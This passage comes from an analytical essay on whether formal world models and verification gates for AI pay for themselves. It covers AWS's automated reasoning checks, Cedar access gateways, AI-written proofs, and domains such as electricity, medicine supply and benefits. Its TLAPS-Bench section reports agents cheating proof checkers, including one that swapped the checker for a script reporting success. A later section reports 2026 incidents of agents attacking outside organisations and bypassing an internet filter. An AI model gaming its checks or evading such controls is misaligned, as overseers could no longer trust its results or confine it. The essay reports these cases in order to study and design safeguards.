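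The formal check did much better than the other methods when a model could keep trying. The researchers let a language model rewrite each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. For 14 of the questions, the source document contained no answer, so any approval was a mistake. The formal check approved an answer to 1 of the 14, the panel of judges to 9, and three other methods based on language models to all 14. The sample is small, but a gate for powerful AI would constantly face a system that can revise its proposal until something passes.

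Reviewing the rules also helps. The researchers spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy, then tested them on 62 statements. After the corrections, the check approved 20 of the 44 correct statements, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. But 18 statements are only enough to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of wrong approvals is below about 15 per cent. The researchers also had access to about two-thirds of the tests while correcting the rules.

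All these figures come from AWS or people working with it, and nearly everyone who wrote the paper works there. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison exactly because the paper's altered version of ConditionalQA is not public. They can rent the service and test it on their own policies and their own chatbots' mistakes. That would be more informative, since An and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors may not resemble real ones.

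### Access rules for agents

Amazon's second product is closer to the gate in the original proposal, because it blocks actions. An AI agent that books appointments or pays refunds does so by calling software tools. In AWS's AgentCore service, each call must pass through a gateway that checks it against rules written in Cedar, a language AWS designed so that software could analyze the rules. Each rule permits or forbids a kind of action for a given user on a given record under stated conditions. The gateway allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

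Buliani and colleagues give the example of a clinic where patients may see only their own records, the agent may book only during business hours, and refunds are capped. The gateway enforces these rules from outside the agent, so they hold even if a patient persuades the agent to try to break them. Before the rules go live, automated reasoning checks them for mistakes, such as a rule that would allow everything or one that can never apply.

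A tool call is already structured data, such as a refund of $80 to customer 512, so no language model has to interpret anything when the agent acts. This removes one of the two translation steps. The other may remain, since customers can describe a rule in English and let the software translate it into Cedar, but a person can check that translation once, before deployment.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes symbolic guardrails from those that use language models to write or apply their rules. The second kind includes the toolkit NeMo Guardrails, which uses models as judges, and nobody can reason formally about how such guardrails will behave. The paper argues that symbolic guardrails are a practical way for risk-averse businesses to get guarantees. It also warns that existing symbolic guardrails may not cover firms' actual requirements and may stop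 agents from finishing their work.

Access rules specify who may do what, but do not account for what happens next. Suppose a clinic's refund limit is $100 and its agent pays the same customer $90 fifty times. Each call passes, and the clinic loses $4,500. A rule could prevent this if the clinic's software supplied a running total, but someone would have to think of that rule first. Access rules cannot be used to predict which patients will miss their appointments if the agent reschedules them.

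### Who buys the checks

In April 2026, AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* named three users of the checks. Amazon's logistics business uses them to compare plans for electric-vehicle charging points with local regulations and technical specifications. AWS reports that this cut an engineer's review from about eight hours to minutes. The car maker Lucid Motors uses the checks on financial forecasts, and First Education & Technology Group uses ten formal rules to screen what an AI tutor tells pupils.

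This is evidence of real use, but it doesn't show how large the demand is. The seller owns the first customer. The consultancy PwC built the other two systems with AWS, and a PwC executive quoted in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) calls his firm AWS's launch collaborator. Lucid's most striking result, a forecast in under a minute instead of weeks, presumably comes mainly from the AI that makes the forecasts. AWS does not say in these accounts how many customers pay for the checks or how much they spend.

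The price is low enough to attract buyers who would never consider a conventional proof. Buliani and colleagues calculate that a start-up with 100,000 chatbot answers a month would pay $13.60 to check them all against one policy. Having people check them, at 50 answers and $40 an hour, would cost $80,000. However, the comparison leaves out the answers that the software does not approve. When An and colleagues tried the product on policies from six businesses, it approved 9 per cent of answers at first and 46 per cent after three rounds of rewriting. If the start-up got the same result and sent the other 54,000 answers to people, it would still pay them $43,200, so it would save less than half of the $80,000. Each check would also add an average of 5 to 15 seconds.

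The product also avoids much of what made formal methods hard to sell in Galois' experience. The client already has a document that its lawyers have approved, and software writes the first version of the rules. Reviewing those rules can still be a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* advises customers to start small, because ten well-tested rules are more useful than a hundred untested ones. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools, added in June 2026, that improve a policy using the customer's own test questions. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to make rules easier to write, even if no one builds a gate for a power grid.

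### Policies and the world

Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. The researchers had to find this ambiguity, but Ryanair can settle it by deciding who qualifies. The modeller of the water tank can't make demand stay below 3 units by deciding that it does. Because a company's policy is whatever the company says it is, modellers have to write and update the rules but do almost no work to validate them against reality. Governments have an even stronger power to decide, which is one reason tax and benefit law has attracted programmers.

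At Lucid, the check confirms that a forecast obeys the company's financial rules, but a forecast could pass and still be very wrong about how many cars people will buy. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* warns that automated reasoning "can't predict future events".

The language itself could describe simple physical systems. An engineer could upload the tank's two inequalities today, and the solver would reject an inflow of 4 at level 9. Each check costs the customer a fraction of a cent. The water company in the earlier game would therefore already have a verifier available. It would still have to pay for the demand records or the narrow outlet that justify the inequalities, and for a small program to stop the valve from opening without approval. If few companies do this, the lack of a verifier is not the reason, at least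 for systems this simple. A real grid would still need a better verifier, because Amazon's may time out on harder arithmetic and its verdicts don't give the probability of a failure.

Some buyers may start by checking plans against engineering rules and later come to need physical models. Regulations for charging points limit things like current and distance, and those limits already reflect what engineers know about heat and electricity. Amazon's logistics business pays only to check its plans against the limits, because standards bodies have worked them out. It would need its own physical model to prove that exceeding a limit was safe, and the savings from the extra capacity would have to cover the model's cost.

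Agents give a better reason to expect new demand. A firm whose chatbot only answers questions can be satisfied once the answers match its policy, but a firm whose agent orders stock or schedules repairs loses money when a permitted action turns out badly, so it has a reason to predict the results. It may not want a formal model for this, however. Insurers, one of the groups AWS hopes to serve, may now buy a proof that they have correctly told a customer what a policy covers. But they have long employed actuaries to predict how often customers will claim, and the actuaries' statistical models can be wrong about any particular customer and still make the business a profit.

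## AI developers and AI agents as users

AI developers may want formal models for themselves, whatever their customers prefer. Some advocates also expect AI to do most of the modelling. If both are true, AI will raise the standalone value s and lower the modelling cost K, and somebody will build the models without waiting for a gate.

### Proofs as training tasks

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which requires hard tasks that a program can score reliably. In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that the leading companies are eager for new tasks of this kind, and suggested verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol. ARIA would release its tools as open source so that the companies could train models on them. Models that learned to use the tools would make the tools more valuable to everyone else.

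Dalrymple also argued that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. Suppose a program meant to sort lists is tested on three of them. It could pass by storing the three right answers, which researchers would call reward hacking. But there is no valid proof that such a program sorts correctly, because the proof would have to cover every possible list.

AI agents have tried to fool proof checkers anyway. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to prove properties of real computer systems and caught three kinds of cheating. One agent added a false assumption, from which anything follows. Another relied on a lemma, or intermediate theorem, it had not proved. A third replaced the checker with a short script that reported success. The researchers blocked these tricks by locking the specification, tracing every lemma behind a proof, and running the final check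 on a clean copy of the system. Dalrymple's claim therefore holds if the developer also protects everything around the checker.

A checker can't detect a specification that states the wrong requirement. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of the programs that had passed in *A benchmark for vericoding*, the study behind the success rates Tegmark reported. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that software had translated badly from another language. The proofs for these programs were valid, but they proved something other than what the task's author intended.

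Developers have large budgets for training tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, which combine tasks with the software that scores them. The £40 million model in the earlier example would cost roughly a twentieth of that.

### Where training demand may stop

The AI researcher Jason Wei's rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is that AI is easier to train on a task if everyone agrees what a good solution is, solutions can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Proofs about a given model meet most of these conditions. Checking whether the model is true of a reservoir may take a year of readings, and only one year can be observed at a time.

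A developer also doesn't need the model to be true. For training, a theorem about an imaginary water network is as good as one about a real network, and a program can easily generate thousands of imaginary networks. The developer would pay for difficult problems, but would have no reason to pay for the demand records a water company uses to check whether its own model is right.

Training demand also declines over time. Once AI models solve nearly all the tasks of some kind, they learn little more from them, and Cheng and colleagues already plan to retire tasks that no longer challenge the best systems. The owner of a water network model would still have to keep the model current for decades.

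Benchmarks could increase this demand somewhat. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that benchmarks influence what the leading laboratories optimise for. A funder could publish a set of modelling problems from water, power and transport, with measurements to score the answers against, for much less than one full model would cost. AI developers might then compete to produce systems that are good at modelling, although somebody else would still have to pay for the models.

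### Agents that consult a model

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of formal knowledge and wants to rebuild the tools to suit them. An engineer might consult a formal model of a pumping station a few times during a project, while an agent that schedules the pumps could consult it before every decision. If the agent consulted the model a million times a year and each answer saved its operator £1, the model would save the operator £1 million a year.

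If operators bought formal models to get better decisions from their AI agents, that would help with the missing-user problem. Adding a gate later would cost only G. But an agent has no budget of its own, so its operator has to prefer a formal model to a simulator or learned model that costs less and is usually right. As the tools mature, Ammann wants to extend the work to uses such as planning tools that give checkable guarantees with their recommendations. An operator will pay extra for the guarantee only where a rare bad plan is very expensive.

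### What proofs cost

Proofs about software have become cheap when someone else supplies the definitions and the statement to prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) compares a company's tool with ordinary coding agents on 100 such tasks from existing verification projects. Without the tool, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex solved 93 to 100 of the tasks, depending on the model and settings, for a total of $68 to $157, or less than $2 a proof. Between 82 and 89 also passed a stricter check for disallowed assumptions. An earlier published result with Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 65, though under different conditions.

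Whole programs are harder to write and prove. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 software projects to write the code and prove that it met specifications that people had reviewed by hand. The best agent proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The remaining specifications tended to depend on facts about the whole project that the agent had not found. In five cases, the specifications allowed agents to replace a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that was easier to prove correct.

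Cheng and colleagues used models of systems used in industry, including a protocol that servers use to elect a leader. Their software gave the agent a model of the servers and asked for a proof that two servers can never lead in the same term. The agent had to find a stronger statement that stays true after every step, namely that each leader has votes from a majority and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. With five servers, two leaders would need three votes each, so at least one server would have voted twice. The best AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 such targets. In separate work with the same tools, the researchers obtained proofs for several database components that engineers had tested heavily but never proved correct.

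AI has also started to prove properties of cyber-physical systems. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on five problems that existing automatic provers could not solve. The system verified all five and found control strategies for four. Two of the researchers had worked on the proofs for ACAS X, which took specialists far more effort.

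In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used thousands of AI agents to translate a 500-page mathematics textbook into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents finished in a week, writing 130,000 lines of code that covered 340 important definitions and theorems. The work cost about $100,000, or about $300 per definition or theorem. The researchers estimate that human experts would have cost at least as much.

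These prices don't transfer directly to other fields. *Please measure verification burden*, written by a proof engineer, guesses that average effort differs by a factor of 10 to 100 between problem areas. At the upper end, a $2 proof in one field might correspond to a $200 proof in another, which would still be a small part of a £40 million modelling cost.

### Models that AI writes

In all of these projects, somebody had already decided what the definitions should describe. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which AI wrote the formal model. The AI was given plain-English descriptions of 20 undergraduate physics problems about moving objects and turned each into a formal model. Software then checked whether the formal model implied the textbook answer. Counting the best of five attempts, OpenAI's o3 succeeded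 on 70 per cent of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45 per cent and GPT-4o on 20 per cent. On the six problems where every AI model failed, the best attempt might have been right but was too complicated for the software to check. Current AI models would probably do better, since o3 dates from early 2025.

In one of the paper's examples, an object covers half a distance at speed v₀, then spends half the remaining time at v₁ and half at v₂. Its average speed is 2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂), which is 15 metres per second if v₀, v₁ and v₂ are 10, 20 and 40. A natural-looking formal model of this journey wrongly allowed every stage to last zero seconds. In that case the object went nowhere, and any average speed counted as correct.

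The software caught the mistake because the researchers had given it the right answer, which an engineer modeling a real reservoir does not have. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with measurements from test runs. This is ordinary validation, and it takes as long as the test runs do.

Software is an intermediate case. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests AI on writing formal models of real software systems and compares the models with logs of what the systems did. A developer can produce more logs by running a program thousands of times overnight. Even so, errors in the models can be hard to see. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) warns that some errors pass every automatic check of grammar and types and are found only during verification or expert review.

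### Reviewing and validating the result

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a project in economics and computing, shows how far review can fall behind AI output. Garg used AI to translate 24 research papers on subjects such as auctions, voting and matching into almost a million lines of Lean. The AI translated 20 of the papers completely, and Garg wrote none of the Lean himself. At list prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones cost $16,416, or roughly $1,000 per paper.

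Although Lean has checked all the proofs, people have checked few of the translations into Lean, which Garg calls the main bottleneck. A reader needs to compare only the paper's own definitions and theorems with their Lean versions, which is much less work than reading the proofs. Yet most researchers in the field can't read Lean, and Garg admits that he could not easily tell whether the Lean definition of one standard method was right. For now, a second AI compares the versions, but it may make the same mistakes as the first because both are copies of the same system.

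These papers are also the closest that AI-written proofs have come to the social world. One is Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on matching, whose method assigns students to colleges so that no student and college would both prefer each other to what they got. The theorem takes everyone's preferences as given, so a city that wanted to predict which schools its families would choose would have to ask them.

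Ammann accepts that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people audit these by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. One of the open questions she lists is how much AI can help before people have to trust it.

If AI makes only part of the work cheaper, K falls less than one would expect from the benchmarks. Suppose that £15 million of the £40 million goes on writing the model and proving things about it, and £25 million on measurements, validation and review. If AI cuts the cost of the first part by 90 per cent, K falls to £26.5 million. The modeller then needs to be only 48 per cent sure that a gate builder will follow, down from 78 per cent, but still has to wait for somebody else.

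### The case for waiting

Developers have a reason to delay building a model if they expect the cost to fall. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award partly for this reason, and a water company could decide to wait on the same grounds. If a model costs £40 million now and will cost £10 million in two years, waiting saves the company £30 million but leaves it without a gate for those two years. It should build now only if going without a gate would cost it more than £15 million a year.

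In the earlier example, the model and gate were together worth £100 million. If that value is spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to £5 million a year, so waiting costs £10 million, saves £30 million and leaves the builders £20 million better off. Interest on the money they haven't yet spent adds slightly to this gain.

| What the builders expect | Average saving from waiting two years | Yearly loss above which they should build now |
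|---|---|---|
| The cost falls from 40 to 10 | 30 | 15 |
| The cost is as likely to stay at 40 as to fall to 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Only writing and proving get cheaper, so the cost falls to 26.5 | 13.5 | 6.75 |
| The cost falls to 10, but there is only an even chance that a gate would be working in those two years | 30 | 30 |

The third row weakens one of the objections to AI as a modeller. If measurement and review stay expensive, AI will not make models cheap, but there is also less to gain by waiting. A sceptic therefore can't rely fully on both the argument from cost and the argument for waiting. The fourth row raises the missing-user problem again, because a model that no gate uses prevents no accidents while its owner waits.

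Waiting should also end at some point. A fall from 40 to 10 in two years means the cost halves each year. Once it reaches 10, waiting another year would save 5, which is no more than the year's loss in the example. After that, the builders would lose more by waiting than they would save.

A gate is easier to justify when the possible harm is very large. If an accident would cost £500 million, a gate that costs £15 million a year would have to prevent one about every 33 years to be worth building. If an accident would cost £100 billion, the gate would only have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 0.015 percentage points, or about 1 in 6,700. But most of a £100 billion loss would fall on people other than the company, so the company may delay building a gate that would benefit the public.

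Some of the work is worth starting early in any case. A water company can install meters now and have AI write the model in two years, when it will have two years of demand records to check the model against. Kabra and colleagues note that the internet holds few models in the formal language they used, so AI developers have little to train on. Publishing a few hundred good, small examples might make later models cheaper to build for everyone, though these examples would be another public good.

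### After the incidents of 2026

Demand could also come from fear. In 2024 Omohundro suspected that big shifts towards verification would not happen until AI had caused disasters. He thought programmers would only need to realise that proofs mattered and get AI to write them, without learning formal methods themselves.

Developers have so far responded to the incidents of 2026 mainly with safeguards that don't require formal proofs. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that a swarm of the company's agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, according to its *Improving our alignment and security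 efforts* (2026). Both companies later promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

In September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent had bypassed a filter on its internet access. A developer that wanted proofs after such an incident would probably start with the software that confines its agents. Engineers could specify what such a filter must block without modelling anything beyond the computers and the network.

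## Choosing a first domain that repays its model

Until gated AI is common, anyone outside the AI companies who pays for a formal world model will do so because the model earns back its cost in its own domain. Railway companies already own such models for signalling. In his 2024 call for application teams, Dalrymple set out how ARIA would look for other domains.

### The seven criteria

Dalrymple wanted domains that could support a demonstration within the programme's four years, and expected a good one to meet all of these criteria:

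| Criterion | What the domain needs | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The same problem in easy and hard versions, such as routing one van or a thousand | Feasibility |
| Known in principle | Broad scientific agreement about how it works, and detailed enough measurements | Feasibility |
| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting data do not swamp the prediction | Feasibility |
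| Need for high trust | Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI there now | Demand |
| Manageable bias | Data without systematic bias, or a plan to stop the model from amplifying it | Feasibility |
| Large-scale relevance | Successful deployment would be worth billions of pounds | Demand |
| Existing baseline | People already handle large cases in some approximate or costly way | Both |

A bus network passes the test of settled science because it is complicated but well understood. Dalrymple preferred problems that are hard only because "there's just a lot of moving parts". An untested drug fails that test because scientists do not yet know its effect. The exact weather three weeks from now fails the test of predictability because a tiny error in today's measurements grows until the forecast is useless. Dalrymple's list of possible areas still includes weather prediction and epidemiology,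 where a model can give useful probabilities without predicting each event.

An existing baseline bears on demand as well as feasibility, because it shows that somebody already spends money on the problem.

The criteria leave out a named buyer, access to data and the cost of upkeep. A named buyer matters because a system could be worth billions to the public without being worth £20 million to any one organisation. Dalrymple asked the pilot teams to show that they could get data and had a believable route to deployment, so he expected them to work this out after ARIA had chosen them. He set no measure for upkeep, although one of his suggested products was a tool for updating grid models when households install solar panels.

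Ammann's 2026 thesis replaces the threshold of billions with one of hundreds of millions of pounds a year in mature use. The new threshold is not necessarily lower, since £300 million a year for ten years comes to £3 billion.

### The break-even rule

A model repays its owner if

(g − u) × T > B,

where B is the cost of building it, u is the yearly upkeep, T is the number of years in use, and g is the yearly gain over the best system that the owner could have tested and used without a gate. If the gain depends on having a gate, B must include the gate too. The comparison is with the best ungated system, which may be much better than what the owner uses today.

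Suppose a model costs £20 million to build and £2 million a year to keep current.

| Yearly gain | Gain after upkeep | Years to repay £20m |
|---|---|---|
| £6m | £4m | 5 |
| £4m | £2m | 10 |
| £3m | £1m | 20 |
| £2m | Nothing | Never |

Halving the gain from £6 million to £3 million quadruples the time needed to repay the model, because upkeep stays the same. With interest at 5 per cent a year, a £6 million gain repays the model in just under 6 years, but a £3 million gain never does, since £1 million a year for ever is worth only £20 million today. If the owner thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that its staff will use the finished model, even the larger gain takes 10 years to repay it, ignoring interest.

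The gain may also shrink as ungated AI improves. If the gain starts at £6 million a year and falls by £1 million each year, then after £2 million in annual upkeep the owner earns £4, £3, £2 and £1 million in the first four years, and nothing after that. The total is £10 million, half of what the model cost. A slow, expensive model is therefore a poor choice for a domain where ungated AI is improving quickly, unless the gate provides something that better predictions cannot.

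### Electricity balancing

Electricity meets the feasibility criteria well. Engineers understand lines and transformers, and can model one street first and work up to a country. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes SAGEflex, a pilot that set out to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that a net-zero British grid would add. Traditional central control can't handle that many devices, so the team proposed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which devices learn to make local decisions that work well together.

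Suppose 100 households share a transformer that can carry 500 kilowatts, and they use 150 for everything except their cars. Each household has one car, which draws 7 kilowatts while charging. If all the chargers learn to start when the price drops, the cars draw 700 kilowatts and overload the transformer. A gate with a model of the street would let at most 50 cars charge at once, because 150 + 50 × 7 = 500. Like the water tank's limit on demand, the 150 kilowatts is an assumption about people, who may use more on a cold evening.

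The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that flexible use of electricity could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040, or $18 billion a year over 15 years. Britain uses roughly 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so its proportional share would be about $180 million a year, and a gain of £6 million would be 4 or 5 per cent of that. But the estimate covers flexibility achieved by any means, and a cheap limiter could hold the cars on the street to 350 kilowatts without any AI. The model would have to repay its cost from whatever better scheduling adds beyond what the limiter achieves.

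The Oxford team says the lack of guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this kind of AI. If so, electricity also meets the criterion of high trust. But operators are adopting other kinds of AI. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes plans by Britain's electricity system operator to prototype AI for its control room and long-term planning. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes the use of explainable AI to set the grid's reserve, the spare capacity NESO holds in case supply falls short.

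A formal model would have to beat tools like these. If reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour, one megawatt held all year costs £87,600. To gain £6 million, the model would have to let NESO hold about 70 megawatts less than the explainable AI would, without making blackouts more likely. But a sound model has to cover failures that nobody can assign a probability to, so it may require more reserve than a statistical forecast. It would then repay its cost only by preventing blackouts, and customers would get most of that benefit.

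Gates have a clearer advantage where decisions are too fast for a person to approve. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* suggests that AI could keep renewable sources from destabilising the grid's frequency. The frequency can change dangerously within seconds, so an operator can't review each adjustment and has to either trust the controller or check its adjustments automatically.

### Medicine supply chains

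The pilot on medicine supply chains produced a detailed account of what users want. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* draws on more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. They spend much of their time compiling data for presentations and writing up quality problems. During a disruption they have to decide quickly, but information arrives slowly and they can't easily tell how a decision about one medicine will affect another. They have little warning of trouble at their suppliers.

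Some of the companies want supply chains that detect and respond to disruptions almost by themselves. Many of the people HASH interviewed wanted to check, approve and change an AI's decisions before they took effect, and did not want full automation soon.

Only one complaint here comes close to a request for a formal world model. Even when an AI system makes few mistakes, staff often redo its analysis by hand because they can't see how it reached its recommendation, so the system adds work. A proof certificate could save some of that effort for people who trust the world model, but it would not explain why one safe plan is better than another.

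HASH, the University of Oxford and other ARIA teams turned a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models. In a later post published by the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, recommends Petri nets for modelling such processes. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token might be a batch of vaccine, and the places might be "in transit", "quarantine", "released" and "delivered". Since the diagram specifies every event that can move a token, software can check whether any sequence of events takes a batch from quarantine to delivery without it being released. In the version HASH uses, a token can also carry quantities that change continuously and at random, such as the batch's temperature.

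Suppose a vaccine can safely spend a total of 12 hours above 8°C, and one batch has already spent 5 when its lorry breaks down. The model predicts that the repair will take between 4 and 9 hours. A gate would reject a plan to wait in the heat, because the batch's total could reach 14 hours. It would accept a transfer to a cold store that takes at most 3 hours, because the total would be at most 8.

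HASH describes six uses for such models:

| Use | Example of a safety rule | Benefit or loss HASH cites |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing temperature damage | Never deliver a batch that still needs assessment | More than $35 billion lost a year worldwide |
| Moving a recipe from laboratory to factory | Keep pressure and heating rate within limits | 10% higher yield, 30% fewer rejected batches |
| Managing suppliers | Do not interrupt critical supply by switching supplier | 19% of organisations put the cost of a major incident at $500 million or more |
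| Scheduling production | Respect limits on staff and equipment | 10–20% more output |
| Planning capacity 5–10 years ahead | Avoid a large shortfall | Up to 20% lower operating costs |
| Responding to disruption | Use only approved routes | No figure |

Most of these figures come from consultancies and describe what better data and planning can achieve, with or without a proof. For capacity planning, HASH accepts that a model can give only probabilities that depend on its assumptions. Some of the safety rules need no model of the physical world. Software only needs to know each batch's status to obey the rule about batches that need assessment, and drug companies already hold back stock until their quality staff release it. Another of HASH's temperature rules forbids actions that increase the risk of damage, and applying it does require a model of routes, delays and heat. Only the savings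 that depend on rules like this can repay the cost of a physical model.

HASH cites the health-data company IQVIA for the $35 billion figure and for an estimate that Europe wastes €4 billion of vaccines a year in cold storage and transport. A gain of £6 million would be less than one part in 4,000 of the worldwide loss, but no single company bears that loss. Suppose one company loses £50 million a year. Good sensors and ordinary forecasts would save £20 million of it, and a gated controller would save £26 million. The model then adds £6 million a year and repays its cost in five years. If better ordinary forecasts raise the £20 million saving to £23 million, the model takes 20 years to repay its cost, although it works as well as before.

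HASH's route to deployment makes this more likely. A company would first combine its data, document how staff make decisions and monitor its shipments. It would then add predictions, recommendations and finally automatic action. HASH expects each step to be worthwhile on its own, which makes it easier for a company to start. But by the time there are decisions for a gate to check, the company will already have collected the savings from monitoring and prediction.

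Access to usable data was the most consistent barrier in the pilot. Some factory machines store data only locally, suppliers may refuse to share theirs, and much of what planners know is not written down. HASH generated synthetic data to build prototypes, but acknowledges needing real data to validate them. Air Cargo Week's *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* lists other barriers to AI in the industry, including internal resistance (70 per cent), regulatory uncertainty (58 per cent) and a lack of skills (48 per cent). A proof might reassure a regulator, but it would do little to ease the skills shortage and could worsen it.

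HASH gave pilot partners free use of its software platform and planned trials with multinational companies for 2026, but it names no company that had agreed to use a gate daily or pay for a formal model. The clearest user so far is HASH itself, whose platform now runs Petrinaut, the open-source library for its Petri nets.

### Clinical-trial design

In another pilot, Lindus Health and the group of Oxford computer scientist Nobuko Yoshida set out to develop reliable AI for designing clinical trials (Lindus Health, 2025). Lindus runs clinical trials and could use the results itself, so it would not have to find a separate customer before starting.

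Some guarantees about a trial do not depend on the drug, so trials can meet the criterion of settled science even though researchers run them because they do not know what the drug does. Suppose researchers look at the results five times during a trial and will stop as soon as the drug appears to work. If each look has a 5 per cent chance of making a useless drug appear effective, the chance that at least one will do so is about 14 per cent. If they lower the chance at each look to 1 per cent, the overall chance cannot exceed 5 per cent, however the results of the looks are related.

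Statisticians already use more refined versions of this calculation, so a model that repeated it would add almost nothing. The larger gains would have to come from predicting things like recruitment, dropouts and side effects, for which the evidence is much weaker. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that trials typically exclude more than 75 per cent of patients, so an AI trained on past trials would learn mostly about the minority that researchers let in. *A policy framework for leveraging generative AI to address enduring challenges* reports that over 40 per cent of trials have flawed protocols (the documents that set out how to run them), but a verifier can catch a flaw only if somebody has written a rule against it.

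Ammann includes trial design among the areas where the benefits run to hundreds of millions of pounds a year. How much of that could repay a model depends on how often the model is reused. With the figures above, a model used for only one three-year trial recovers £12 million of its £20 million cost. To recover the rest, it would have to work for other drugs and diseases, and each would need new evidence.

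### Benefit eligibility

ARIA's list of areas does not include welfare benefits. The nearest pilot is Oxford's project on checking the AI systems that run business processes. A benefits office could use the same method for claims. Suppose its AI decides which claims to investigate for fraud, and 15 per cent of investigations take more than eight weeks. If the specification allows at most 1 per cent of eligible people to wait that long because of an investigation, the AI may investigate at most one in 15 eligible people, since 15 per cent of one-fifteenth is 1 per cent.

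Government benefits do well as a first domain on everything the seven criteria leave out. The government is an obvious buyer, already holds the claims data, and knows when the rules change because it sets them.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid more than £9 billion in 2024–25, mostly because of fraud and claimants' mistakes, such as failing to report a change in earnings. A verifier would correctly prove that a claimant is entitled to £290 on the earnings she reported, even if she had earned more. To recover the money, the department needs better information about earnings, which it can get without a formal model.

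A proof can also help a government apply a bad rule consistently. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, checked people's benefits against their yearly income averaged across fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while properly claiming benefits. The government wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A program that calculated these averages perfectly would have passed verification against that rule. Checking the rule against individual payslips would have exposed the error and taken much less work than a proof.

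To predict how people will respond to a change in benefits, a modeller would need to know how they choose their hours of work and whether they will apply at all. For this kind of prediction, benefits fail the test of settled science. They also fail the test of bias, because records of past decisions contain the prejudices and mistakes of the people who made them. An agency that wants a guarantee would do better to model only the rules and the flow of claims.

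### Which operator would pay first

| Domain | Likely buyer | Who has the data | What the model has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | NESO or a local network company | Mostly the buyer, but some is with households and device makers | Simple limiters and the operator's own AI |
| Medicine supply | A drug company | Many suppliers, factories and carriers | Better sensors, forecasts and spare stock |
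| Trial design | A drug company or a firm that runs trials | The sponsors of past trials | Statisticians' existing methods |
| Benefits | A government department | The department, apart from what claimants don't report | Existing software and ordinary checks |

Electricity looks like the best of these domains for a physical model. One organisation can commission the model, use it for decades and maintain it together with the network models it already has. A drug company could recover its costs sooner if its losses from heat are large, but it would have to negotiate for data with firms that have little to gain. A verifier would be easiest to sell in benefits, though that is also one of the hardest domains in which to justify a model of human behaviour.

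ARIA's published pilot results don't include a measurement of g for any of these domains, and the cancelled second phase would have been the first real test of g. Oxford's announcement of the nine teams describes its projects' aims but names no grid operator that had agreed to use the results.

An operator can put a rough upper limit on the gain before it pays for a model. It can add up the losses in five years of records that the best ungated system would not have prevented, plus the cost of any reserves or spare stock that a guarantee might let it reduce. If these average less than £2 million a year, even a perfect model would not cover its £2 million upkeep. However, five years of records will probably omit the rarest disasters. An accident that costs £500 million and happens once a century adds £5 million a year to the expected loss, which is enough to change the answer, and the operator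 would have to estimate its frequency without having seen one.

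## Earlier large formalisation projects and who used them

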